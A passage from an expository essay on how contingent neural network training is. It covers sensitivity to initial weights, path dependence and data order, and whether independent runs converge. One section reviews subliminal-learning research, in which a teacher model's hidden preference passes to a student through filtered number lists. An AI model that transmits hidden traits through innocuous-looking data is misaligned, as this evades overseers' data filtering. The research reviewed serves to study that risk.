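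The control could miss a better reordering, because the algorithm finds only an approximate match. Kwok and colleagues think this unlikely, because the same method somewhat lowers barriers between networks with unrelated initial weights, where matching should be harder. In the transformers they tested, the method left every unit in place, so it hardly served as a control there. The control also considers only reordering, though other changes can leave a function intact. In the one-weight example, w = +1 and w = −1 gave the same outputs despite their different signs.

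Comparing internal representations avoids much of this problem, because CKA is unaffected by reordering and changes of sign. Kwok and colleagues found that earlier and larger perturbations made the networks' final representations less similar, and that less similar representations were associated with higher barriers. Pooling the predictions of the two ResNet-20 copies also helped more when their representations differed more, which suggests that the copies made different mistakes. This pattern did not hold for a larger image transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

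These are differences between networks of about equal quality. Across all the CIFAR-10 recipes that Kwok and colleagues tried, test accuracy stayed between 88% and 90%.

### Recipes and starting points that reduce the effect

A run's sensitivity also depends on the training recipe. Kwok and colleagues reduced it by extending the warm-up, the opening stretch in which the step size rises to its full value, from 2% to 20% of training. Using a wider network with fewer layers and a similar number of weights reduced it more. They suggest that such a network behaves more like the idealized case of infinite width, in which training is approximately linear. Combining the two changes reduced the barriers further, but perturbing the initial weights still produced some. Whether any practical recipe removes the effect entirely is an open question.

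Another way to reduce the effect of small perturbations is to pre-train the network, which means training it at length on general data before fine-tuning it more briefly on a particular task. When Kwok and colleagues pre-trained a ResNet-50 on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, perturbations of up to 1% at the start of fine-tuning left barriers that rounded to zero. Fine-tuning from a checkpoint taken early in pre-training was much less stable.

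In language models, more pre-training sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. MultiBERT is a set of language models released with checkpoints from throughout pre-training. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned two of them from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On QNLI and RTE, two tasks that test whether one piece of text supports another, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. They saw a similar trend when they fine-tuned OLMo, a model with a billion weights, on school mathematics problems, starting from checkpoints trained on between 4 billion and 3 trillion tokens of text.

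The researchers speculate that long pre-training fits a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle. Any such brittleness didn't show in accuracy on QNLI, where the final checkpoint of one of the two MultiBERT models reached 91% after fine-tuning, compared with 89% and 84% for its earlier checkpoints. A starting point can therefore lead to better results while making the basin more sensitive to small disturbances.

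### Whether training is chaotic

Kwok and colleagues call this sensitivity the butterfly effect and describe the early phase of training as chaotic. Both terms come from the study of dynamical systems, where chaos requires more than a small cause with a large effect. The gap between two nearby trajectories must, at least while it remains small, grow exponentially:

gap after t steps ≈ initial gap × e^(λt)

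The rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average growth rate of a vanishingly small gap between two trajectories over a long run. Nearby trajectories separate exponentially when λ is positive and draw together when it is negative.

The rule from List and Pivato that doubles s in the lower half of its range and folds back the upper half is chaotic in this sense. Each step doubles a small gap, so λ is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Two starting points a billionth apart will be far apart after about thirty steps. The system never settles down, so a new small disturbance has the same effect whenever it occurs.

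In the one-weight example, a small cause has a lasting effect without chaos. Near zero, each step multiplies the gap between two nearby runs by 1.1, a growth rate of about 0.095. Near a minimum, each step multiplies it by 0.8, a rate of about −0.22. A run spends a short time in the first region and the rest in the second, so its Lyapunov exponent is about −0.22. Whether the weight starts at +0.01 or −0.01 still decides where the run ends, because the two points are in different basins. Once the runs have separated, each is as insensitive to small changes as Beatty's marble.

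For gradient descent in general, the growth of a small gap depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how fast the slope changes as the weights move. In a direction with curvature h, a step of size η multiplies the gap by

1 − ηh

The gap grows if the curvature h is negative, as on top of a ridge, or if h exceeds 2/η, where the valley is so narrow that each step overshoots and lands further up the other side. In the example, h is −1 at zero and +2 at either minimum, so each step multiplies a small gap by 1.1 near zero and by 0.8 near a minimum. A network has many directions, and both its curvature and its step size change during training. But if this linear approximation held throughout, Kwok and colleagues would have expected exponential growth and final gaps proportional to the size of the perturbation.

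Neither the distance between the two copies' weights nor the barrier between them grew exponentially during training, and the curves for different perturbation sizes were nearly indistinguishable. The fine-tuning results show how little the size of the perturbation can matter. At the start of fine-tuning ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 0.001% left the copies 39.4 apart at the end, and one a thousand times larger left them 40.4 apart. The barrier was zero in both cases, so the perturbation changed the exact weights but the copies still ended in the same basin.

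Growth could still be exponential for a short time in the first steps. If it slows once the copies have separated, a larger perturbation would only make them separate sooner, and the curves would soon coincide. Kwok and colleagues don't settle what the mechanism is. Their experiments support the claim that early training is sensitive to initial conditions, but they don't establish chaos in the technical sense, and the rapid loss of sensitivity is a reason not to call a whole run chaotic.

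### What one weight explains

Suppose a trained network labels a photograph of a cat as a dog, but would have labeled it correctly if one initial weight had been larger by a single bit. In an ordinary sense, the value of that weight caused the error. But this explains very little about why the network made the error.

One reason is that many other answers are equally good. Summers and Dinneen chose a different weight at random in each run and moved it up or down at random, and the results varied about as much as if they had replaced the whole initialization. Countless other tiny changes might have corrected the same label. The answer also doesn't explain why changing the weight helped rather than hurt. Without running the training again, nobody could have worked out that raising the weight would help the network recognize cats, or this cat.

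In the whale's case, by contrast, few other ancestors would have left it with that pelvis, and anyone who knows that the ancestor walked on four legs can see why the leftover is a pelvis. Beatty's causal-dependence sense covers both the whale and the one-bit change, since each outcome would have been different if the earlier state had been different. But he also says that historical constraints inscribe the future with the past. A one-bit change affects the outcome, but no one knows how to identify the change from the outcome.

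The general fact that a newly initialized network is unstable does explain why two almost identical runs reached different outcomes, but not why either run reached the outcome it did. It also doesn't establish how likely the weight was to have been different, so an outcome that was sensitive to the weight might still have been inevitable.

### When a shared start carries a trait

Subliminal learning is a case where early conditions seem to explain more. In work reported in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a language model, the teacher, a preference such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number in the right format, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the lists. The student often named owls as its favourite animal afterwards. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026),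 Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student sharing an initialization, and found no transfer between independently initialized models.

A network with one adjustable weight h and two outputs shows how a shared start could matter. The main output is h, a spare output is 2h, and teacher and student both start at h = 1. Training the teacher on its main output moves h to 1.1, which also raises its spare output from 2 to 2.2. If the student then trains only to match the spare output, its h also moves to 1.1, and so does its main output. If the student's random draw had instead made its spare output −2h, it would have to move h to −1.1 to match 2.2. Its main output would then move away from the teacher's, so training on the teacher's spare output helps only a student whose outputs depend on h in the same way.

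Cloud and colleagues' theory extends this to any student that starts close enough to the teacher and takes a single gradient step. Real training takes many steps, so Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect persists. They trained a small teacher network to classify digits with ten of its outputs, leaving three spare outputs that stood for no digit. They then trained a student with the same initial weights to match only the teacher's spare outputs, on images of random noise. The student never trained on a digit, but it classified 55% of test digits correctly on average over 100 seeds, compared with about 10% for guessing.

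On 78% of steps, the student's updates slightly tended to improve its digit classification. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that did this, the student matched the spare outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. This shows that the student acquires the ability through that part of the updates. Every student shared its teacher's initial weights, so the experiment doesn't test whether sharing them is necessary.

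This dependence differs in kind from the one that the one-weight perturbations revealed, and is closer to the whale's ancestry than to a flipped bit. According to the theory, the student only has to start near the teacher, so changing one of its weights slightly should make little difference to the transfer. The initialization as a whole matters, and it helps to explain why this teacher's outputs push this student towards this teacher's trait.

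In language models, however, a shared initialization is neither strictly necessary nor enough. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is necessary, because only networks that start out very similar will develop the same internal links between a preference and a pattern of numbers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) also reports no transfer of a letter-counting skill between different base models. But Tang and colleagues found transfer between models with different initial weights. They used small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. Some shared their initial weights, some shared their pre-training data or its order, and some shared neither. They counted how many students developed a stronger preference for the target animal than any student in a control group.

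| What teacher and student shared | Pythia: students above every control | Pythia: median gain of those students | OLMo: students above every control | OLMo: median gain of those students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same pre-trained model | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data order (Pythia) or data source (OLMo) only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
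| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

The gains are increases in the probability that the student gives to the target animal. Even the weakest conditions beat the controls far more often than expected by chance, though some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models came only after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. In a second set-up, students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word instead of its finished lists, and students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage.

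Even with the same pre-trained model, transfer depends on how the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. They found that transfer was strongest for medium-sized additions, vanished when they trained all the weights, and usually faded if the instructions at the top of the prompt changed between training and testing. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute that medium-sized additions transfer best. When they tuned the step size separately for each size of addition, the smallest transferred the preference best. With one set of number lists, a student with the smallest addition named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for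 a student with all its weights trained. Tang and colleagues, however, did obtain transfer in Pythia by training all the weights.

When researchers say that a language-model teacher and student share an initialization, they usually mean that both were fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model. The two therefore share a long training history as well as their original random weights, and in Pythia much of the transfer from teacher to student depended on that history. When pairs had the same initial weights but had seen the pre-training data in different orders, the median gain fell from 35.3 points to 6.0.

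## The view that the order of training events matters

Preferences passed only weakly between two Pythia models that shared their initial weights but had trained on the same text in different orders. We would expect this if training is contingent in the third sense, path dependence. But an outcome can depend on a long history without depending on the order of events, and much of the evidence that history matters doesn't show whether the order does.

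### Three kinds of urn

In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) distinguishes three ways a process can depend on its history. He illustrates them with an urn of maroon and brown balls. In each period someone draws a ball at random, returns it, and adds more balls according to a fixed rule. The history is the list of colours drawn so far.

The weakest form is state dependence. A process is state-dependent if we can sort its possible histories into a fixed, finite number of states, and the chances of the next outcome depend only on the current state. For example, if two parties take turns at the top of the ballot, we only need to know which came first at the last election to know which will come first at the next.

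A process has what Page calls phat dependence (an anagram of "path") if the next outcome depends on which outcomes have occurred but not on their order. His example is the Pólya urn, which starts with one ball of each colour. Each drawn ball goes back into the urn with another of the same colour. After three maroon draws and one brown, the urn holds four maroon balls and two brown, so the next draw is maroon with probability 2/3, whether the brown ball came first or last. Social scientists often use this urn as their standard model of path dependence, which Page considers a mistake.

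A process is path-dependent if the order of events can matter too. In another of Page's urns, the first draw adds one ball of the colour drawn, the second adds two, the third four, and so on. Drawing maroon then brown leaves two maroon balls and three brown, so the chance of drawing maroon next is 2/5. Drawing brown then maroon reverses these numbers, and the chance is 3/5. This definition is narrower than the common one in AI alignment, where "path dependence" often covers any sensitivity to how training went.

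Some learning programs have only phat dependence. A simple spam filter that counts how often each word occurs in spam ends with the same counts however we shuffle the messages. Order did matter for the one-weight network, which reached −0.01 after a step on A and then B, but +0.01 after B and then A.

### Effects along the way and effects in the long run

Page also distinguishes the effect of history on the outcome in a given period from its effect on the long-run distribution of outcomes. In his balancing urn, each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour. If the first ball drawn is maroon, the urn then holds one maroon ball and two brown, so brown is more likely next. Every draw changes the chances for the next, yet the share of maroon balls always tends to one half.

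Early draws can also have a permanent influence. In one urn, the first draw determines the colour of about half the balls ever added, the second draw about a quarter, and so on. The long-run share of maroon lies between a half and three quarters if the first two draws are maroon and then brown, but between a quarter and a half if their order is reversed.

The one-weight network can behave in either way. Its two runs come together if training continues on ½w², but stay apart if it continues on C without noise. Page discusses a theorem about when a process's history must stop affecting it, which is relevant to whether later training erases the effects of earlier training. The distinction is harder to apply to real training runs because developers stop them after a set number of steps, and two runs that differ at the last step might have come together if training had continued.

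Page also warns against confusing early path dependence with sensitivity to initial conditions, which is a property of deterministic systems. In early path dependence, chance events near the beginning change how likely later outcomes are without determining which one occurs. Page's example is the common law, where courts give weight to past decisions but sometimes overturn them.

Kwok and colleagues changed one initial weight and kept all the later noise identical, which tests sensitivity to initial conditions. A test for early path dependence would keep the initial weights the same, reorder the early batches, let the later noise vary, and check whether the share of runs reaching each outcome changed. Frankle and colleagues came closer to this, but they trained each copy of the network on differently augmented images as well as in a different order.

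### Order as a cause that changes probabilities

In *Historicity in biology* (2009), the philosopher Eric Cyr Desjardins starts from the idea that historical processes retain information from the past. Ereshefsky and Turner, in *Historicity and explanation*, summarize his later account as three conditions. More than one past must have been possible, more than one outcome must have been possible, and the probability of a given outcome must depend on which past occurred.

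Desjardins divides this kind of dependence into two forms, dependence on initial conditions and path dependence. Ereshefsky (2014), in *Species, Historicity, and Path Dependency*, illustrates the first with a man at the Chernobyl disaster, whose chance of dying from radiation depends largely on the dose he received there. In path dependence, the events along the way and their order also change the probability of the outcome. Ereshefsky's example is Lenski's twelve populations of *E. coli*, one of which, on his account, came to feed on citrate because certain mutations occurred in a particular order. Blount et al. (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, also say that the order in which mutations appear is one of the things that can make evolution unrepeatable.

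The twelve populations don't isolate the effect of order, though, because they acquired different mutations as well as in different orders. A test of order alone would need two populations that acquired the same mutations in different orders. In neural network training, an experimenter can run the equivalent test just by reordering the data.

The one-weight network shows what a positive result would look like. Suppose a run takes one step on A and one on B, in either order, and then trains on C with noisy batches. If the run took B first, the weight is +0.01 when training on C begins, and it ends at +1 about two times in three. If the run took A first, the weight starts that stage at −0.01 and ends at +1 about one time in three. Taking B first roughly doubles the probability of ending at +1, although the order doesn't determine where any single run will end.

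Desjardins sets no limit on how probable a historically contingent outcome can be, so an outcome can depend on its path and still be easy to predict. Ereshefsky and Turner agree, and they object to Beatty's view that we need historical narratives when we couldn't otherwise know what will happen next.

### The objection from the present state

A critic could reply that training never really depends on its path. The program's next step depends on the current weights, what the optimizer has stored from earlier steps, the current position in the data, and the state of the random number generator. Two runs that agree on all of these will continue identically, however they got there. In Page's terms, training would be only state-dependent, and someone with a complete checkpoint would not need to know the run's history to continue it.

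Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, accept the premise but still hold that training has memory. Their definition compares what we can predict about the next update with and without the history:

P(next update | weights, batch, history) ≠ P(next update | weights, batch)

Training has memory at a given step if the two distributions differ. If we add to the right-hand side everything the program carries forward, including the optimizer's stored values and the position in the data, the two distributions become equal by construction. Whether training has memory therefore depends on what we count as its present state.

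The usual reply to the critic is that the same move would make any process state-dependent. Page points out that we can define the state of a process as its entire history so far, which would make the term trivial. He therefore requires the set of states to be finite and fixed, which rules out complete histories because the number of possible histories grows with every period.

However, that restriction doesn't refute the critic's objection. A million 32-bit weights have 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, a huge but finite number that doesn't grow during training. If the state also includes a step counter, and so records the current step size, a run of fixed length seems to meet Page's definition of state dependence.

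A better reply is that the present state can contain a record of the order. In the urn where the additions double, the current mix of balls and the number of draws so far determine the odds of the next draw and how many balls it adds. But Page shows that an urn with 14 maroon balls and 19 brown can have reached that mix only through the sequence maroon, brown, maroon, maroon, brown. Similarly, the sign of the one-weight network's weight after it has taken its steps on A and B from zero shows which came first. So a process that is state-dependent when we describe it by its weights can also be path-dependent when we describe it by its data.

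The claim that order matters therefore depends on using a coarser description of the past, just as the claim of unpredictability depended on leaving out the seed. The natural choice is to describe only which data the network has seen and how often. Under that description, training is path-dependent if two runs with the same initial weights and the same data in different orders can reach different outcomes, or reach the same outcomes with different probabilities.

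Some learning programs, such as the spam filter, turn out the same whatever the order of their training events. When order does matter, a developer who combines two datasets has to decide which comes first, and someone who knows only what data a model trained on may be missing part of the explanation for how it turned out.

### Why A then B differs from B then A

For gradient descent, we can work out the effect of swapping two steps. Let the weights start at θ, let η be the step size, and let g_A and g_B be the gradients at θ for two batches, A and B. A step on A moves the weights to

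θ − ηg_A

The gradient for B is no longer g_B, because the weights have moved. How much it has changed depends on the curvature of B's loss. The matrix of second derivatives, H_B, records how fast each slope of that loss changes as each weight moves. To a first approximation, the gradient for B at the new point is

g_B − ηH_B g_A

The step on B subtracts η times this, so the two steps together give

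A then B: θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

Exchanging the labels gives the result of the opposite order:

B then A: θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B

The terms in η are the same in both, so they cancel when we subtract the second line from the first:

(A then B) − (B then A) = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

In the one-weight example, η is 0.1, the slopes at zero are −1 for A and +1 for B, and both curvatures are 1. The formula gives 0.01 × (−1 − 1) = −0.02, which matches the earlier result of −0.01 minus +0.01. The match is exact because the slopes of A and B change at a constant rate. For most losses, the difference would also include smaller terms in η³ and higher powers.

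By the same formula, order makes no difference, to this approximation, if neither loss is curved or if H_B g_A equals H_A g_B. For example, the losses ½w² and w² have the same minimum and meet the second condition. With a step size of 0.1, a step on the first multiplies the weight by 0.9 and a step on the second multiplies it by 0.8, so the two steps multiply it by 0.72 in either order.

A single swap changes very little when the step size is small. With a step size of 0.001, η² is a millionth. But an epoch of 1,000 batches contains about 500,000 pairs, and to the same approximation, reordering the epoch adds one such term for every pair whose order has changed. These terms add up if they point the same way and mostly cancel if their directions are unrelated.

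Even a tiny difference early in training might send a run to a different basin. Changing a single initial weight did so in Kwok and colleagues' experiments, and swapping two early batches plausibly could too.

### Where a run stores its past

The critic is right that the order of past events can affect later training only through what the run has stored. The weights are the most lasting store, and the difference of η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B) remains in them even if the developer resets everything else before the next stage.

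The optimizer is another store. Many optimizers use momentum, which means that they move the weights along a running average of recent gradients instead of following the latest gradient alone. With v for the average and g for the new gradient, the rule is

v(t) = βv(t−1) + (1 − β)g(t)

Each step multiplies the influence of past gradients on the average by β, so their influence halves every log 0.5 / log β steps. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis calculate this half-life as about 7 steps for β = 0.9, 69 for β = 0.99 and 693 for β = 0.999.

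Momentum makes order matter even when the losses have no curvature, though only for a while. Suppose a weight starts at 0, with a step size of 0.1 and β = 0.9. The first batch has a slope of −1 at every value of the weight, and the second has a slope of +1. After two steps the weight is at 0.009, while reversing the batches puts it at −0.009. If all later slopes are zero, the running average of the slopes decays to zero and both weights drift back to 0. The difference lasts only if training stops before then, or if a curved loss sends the two runs in different directions in the meantime.

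The data sampler, the part of the program that chooses the next batch, also carries information forward. Many samplers go through a shuffled list of all the examples once per epoch, so the examples already used determine which ones remain. Other samplers choose an example more often when the network's loss on it is high, so the choice of data depends on what the network has learned from earlier data. Some training programs store other information too, such as a slowly changing average of the network's past weights that supplies training targets for the network.

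Sevetlidis and Pavlidis propose a replay experiment to measure how much one store of a run's past matters. The experimenter copies a run partway through and changes one store in one copy, for instance by setting its momentum to zero. Both copies train on identical batches for a short period, then continue normally to the end. The experimenter compares their outputs after the short period and again at the end of training. For momentum, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis suggest a short period of one or two half-lives. They found that published studies rarely isolate a single store like this. We therefore know several ways that earlier training can affect later training, but not much about their relative importance.

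### Sums in a fixed order

*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, reports a case where the order of the data seems to have determined whether a network learned its task at all. LeDoux trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 9,973, keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 9,973. For example, 9,970 + 5 gives 2. The training set contained 300,000 of the roughly 100 million possible pairs.

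The main comparison used four runs with the same initial weights, training pairs and settings. Every run used each pair once per epoch, and training ended after 5,000 epochs or when the network got 99.5% of the test sums right.

| Order of the training pairs | Same order every epoch? | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| By the first number's remainder after division by 99 | Yes | 99.5% by epoch 487 |
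| Random | Yes | 99.5% by epoch 659 |
| Random, reshuffled each epoch | No | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| By the answer to the sum | Yes | 0.01% after 5,000 epochs |

Guessing would give 0.01%. The network trained on reshuffled data memorized its training pairs but didn't learn the general rule. The one trained on pairs sorted by answer learned neither the pairs nor the rule, so a fixed order isn't enough by itself.

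LeDoux explains the results with the curvature term ηH_B g_A from the derivation above. When the order is the same in every epoch, these terms recur and can add up, whereas reshuffling makes them point in different directions and cancel over time. They can prevent learning if they add up in an unhelpful direction, as LeDoux thinks they did when the pairs were sorted by answer. LeDoux estimated that order accounted for between 83% and 89% of each epoch's gradient in all four runs, so the size of the effect didn't distinguish the runs that succeeded from those that failed. LeDoux attributes the difference to whether the effects were consistent and whether they suited the task.

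The evidence for the contrast with reshuffled data is limited. LeDoux tried further seeds only for the two orders that succeeded, so the figure of 0.30% comes from a single run. With more training, that run might also have learned the rule. Networks trained on such sums often start to generalize long after memorizing the training data, a delay called grokking. In Page's terms, order may have affected how soon the network learned the rule but not the long-run outcome.

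Results on a smaller version of the task fit that interpretation. LeDoux trained networks to add modulo 97 on about a quarter of all possible pairs and averaged the results over five seeds. Networks given reshuffled data also learned the rule, taking 253 epochs compared with 230 for either fixed order. The gap grew when LeDoux weakened weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training. Reshuffled data then took 1,776 epochs and a fixed random order 1,206. Order changed the speed of learning, but all these networks reached the same result.

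The four runs also differed in which pairs shared a batch, because rearranging the pairs groups them differently. A fixed order then keeps the same pairs together in every epoch. When LeDoux sorted the pairs by answer, each batch covered only eight or nine of the 9,973 possible answers. One could separate the effect of order from the effect of batch composition by keeping the batches fixed and shuffling only their sequence, but LeDoux leaves this to future work.

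Another of LeDoux's findings doesn't depend on the reshuffled run. Networks can solve sums of this kind by representing the numbers as positions on circles. A circle's frequency is the number of times the position goes round it as the numbers run from 0 to 9,972. In the run sorted by remainders, 101 was the strongest frequency in the network's representation of the numbers by the third epoch. LeDoux traces this to the sorting rule, because 9,973 divided by 99 is about 101. No individual training pair shows how the data were sorted, so the network must have picked up the pattern from the order of the pairs.

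The same frequency was strongest for all six seeds LeDoux tried with this order, although each seed changed both the initial weights and the selection of training pairs. If the finding holds, an outcome can depend on order and still be predictable, as Desjardins's account allows. Anyone who knew the sorting rule could have predicted the strongest frequency before training began, without knowing the initial weights. It was harder to predict whether the network would master the task. Five of the six runs did so within 700 epochs, while the other stalled at 20% to 25% accuracy, with 101 still its strongest frequency.

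## The view that independent runs converge on what matters

LeDoux's six runs on pairs sorted by remainder began from different weights, but all ended with the same strongest frequency. People who doubt that training is contingent in any important way expect most results to look like this. They accept that runs take different paths through weight space, but think the networks they produce are interchangeable for most purposes.

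### Many routes, few destinations

The biological form of this view comes from the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris. Zachary Blount, a biologist on Lenski's team, quotes him in American Scientist (2017): "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited." Conway Morris's evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar traits. He thinks that natural selection repeatedly produces the same solutions, and that few workable ones may exist.

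The evidence from the Caribbean lizards supports his view. In 1998 Losos and colleagues showed that a twig lizard's closest relatives are usually the other kinds of lizard on its own island, not the twig lizards elsewhere, so similar sets of lizards evolved several times. The evidence from Lenski's bacteria supports his view in part. By 60,000 generations the twelve populations had reached very similar levels of fitness, and all had larger cells than their ancestor. But each had a different set of mutations, half had developed defects in DNA repair, and one could feed on citrate.

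Convergence doesn't always count against Gould. McConwell and Currie argue that it depends on which process produced the convergence. Their example is colour vision. Early mammals had two colour pigments. Some primates later evolved a third, and so did some marsupials, including the quokka. Quokkas eat grass and leaves, and nothing suggests that their ancestors ate fruit, so there is no evidence that natural selection in similar environments favoured a third pigment in both lineages because it helped them spot ripe fruit. McConwell and Currie think the convergence happened partly because both lineages inherited developmental resources that made a third pigment easy to evolve. If so, it depended on history. Cuttlefish have excellent eyes and signal with elaborate patterns, but they seem to be colour-blind, perhaps because they inherited no such resources.

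When two networks trained from different seeds agree, it may be because the data leave only one good solution, which almost any training recipe would find. Or the networks may share an architecture that makes one solution easy to reach, and another architecture would have led to a different one. The seed makes little difference in either case, but in the second the outcome still depends on the choice of architecture.

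### The same network with its units renumbered

One argument for convergence is that many differences between trained weights are only differences in how the hidden units are numbered. Suppose a network has two hidden units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The first unit receives x, the second receives −x, and the network adds their outputs, so it computes the absolute value of x. For x = −3, the units output 0 and 3, which add up to 3. Swapping the numbers of the two units changes the order of the weights, but the network still computes the absolute value of x.

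A second network computes the same function with its two units swapped, so its incoming weights are −1 and 1 instead of 1 and −1. Halfway between the two networks both weights are 0, so the output is 0 for every x. A high loss barrier therefore separates two perfect networks, but it disappears if we renumber the units of one of them. In a larger network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, the units can be ordered in about 10⁵²⁷⁹ equivalent ways.

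Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that independent training runs usually end in the same loss basin once we allow for such renumbering. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues developed methods for finding a suitable order and used them to remove the barrier between independently trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10. The methods worked better in wider networks. The paper also gave a counterexample to the idea that all solutions share one basin. Renumbering did not lower the barriers that Kwok and colleagues produced with small perturbations.

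Even if the conjecture were true of every network, it would not show that independent runs learn the same function. Renumbering doesn't change a network's outputs, so it can't explain why two networks make different predictions. Summers and Dinneen's networks disagreed on more than a tenth of the test images, and anyone who defends convergence needs some other reason to discount that disagreement.

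### Lucky seeds and finite test sets

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) offers such a reason. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, using the same recipe with different seeds. On average, the networks labelled 94.42% of the 10,000 test images correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst networks were 1.4 points apart, which looks important because the two leading methods on this benchmark were usually less than a point apart.

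But a network can also score well because the test set happens to contain images that suit it. To test whether some seeds produce better networks, Jordan split the test images into two halves, since a better network should do well on both. The quarter of networks that scored highest on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second. Choosing a seed for its high test score therefore improves accuracy on new images by almost nothing.

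Jordan explains this by showing that the errors are nearly independent. One test image was labelled correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If success on one image doesn't affect the chance of success on the other, about 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of networks should get both right. The actual figure was 21.83%. Each network's score is therefore much like the result of 10,000 tosses of differently weighted coins. If ε is the share of runs that get a given image wrong, and n is the number of images, the variance of the score should be

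(1/n²) × the sum of ε(1 − ε) over all the images

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. Real differences in quality between the networks can explain only the excess. Because variances add, the standard deviation of those differences is about √(0.149² − 0.145²) = 0.034 points. Jordan's own estimate, from unrounded figures, is 0.033. On new images of the same kind, the networks' true accuracies therefore typically differ from the average by about three images in 10,000.

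He also shows why the coin tosses have to be there. Take a task with two classes, and suppose that a share q of runs label a certain group of images positive. Trained networks tend to be calibrated, which means that about a share q of those images really are positive. A randomly chosen run then mislabels an image from the group with probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

The variance of a single image's result is q(1 − q), which is half the error rate. If the runs don't differ in true accuracy, the variance of the score on n images is therefore about the error rate divided by 2n. With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 images, that gives a standard deviation of 0.16 points. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10, and it fitted the results closely. So the spread in scores is what we would expect from calibrated networks that are all equally accurate.

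This conclusion depends on how the networks are trained. Jordan's networks differed in quality when trained for four epochs instead of 64, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.52 points. Doubling the learning rate from its best value increased the variance in true accuracy about fivefold. When he fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases, the standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Differences between the image networks were also larger on images unlike the training data.

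Equally accurate networks can also make different predictions. When Jordan multiplied a single initial weight by 1.001 and trained for 128 epochs, the changed and unchanged networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. Jordan confirms Summers and Dinneen's finding that a tiny change alters many individual predictions, but also shows that the altered network performs almost exactly as well.

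### Models that grow alike

Jordan compares runs of one recipe, but *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a bolder claim about models with different architectures and kinds of data. It reports that as vision and language models get larger, they measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways. For example, a vision model might place photographs of two dogs close together and a photograph of a lorry far away, while a language model does the same with their captions. Huh and colleagues suggest that models are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal reality.

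If such different recipes produce similar representations, we would expect two runs of the same recipe with different seeds to do so as well. But the comparison doesn't test this directly, and later work has questioned how much of the similarity is real.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that size alone can raise the scores. Width is one reason, because CKA gives even unrelated representations a positive score when they have many dimensions and the sample is small. The score expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to the ratio of dimensions to inputs. In the standard test, which uses 1,024 image-text pairs, this ratio ranges from about 0.2 to 8.

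Greater depth also raises similarity scores, because researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so their scores would rise even if the models had nothing in common.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the texts so that they no longer matched the images, and then recomputing the best score many times. Let τ be a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

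(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. An observed score of 0.50 looks respectable, but if τ is 0.40, the calibrated score is only about 0.17.

After this correction, CKA no longer rose systematically with model size, and its correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a different measure, which counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. The models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the items were. Models that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but they can agree on neighbours without agreeing on distances. For instance, points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line have the same nearest neighbours as points at 0, 1 and 30. Gröger and colleagues call the surviving claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis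 and say that it refines the Platonic one.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. The local measures look at which items are neighbours and the global ones look at distances, so the results do not yet show that models agree locally and disagree globally.

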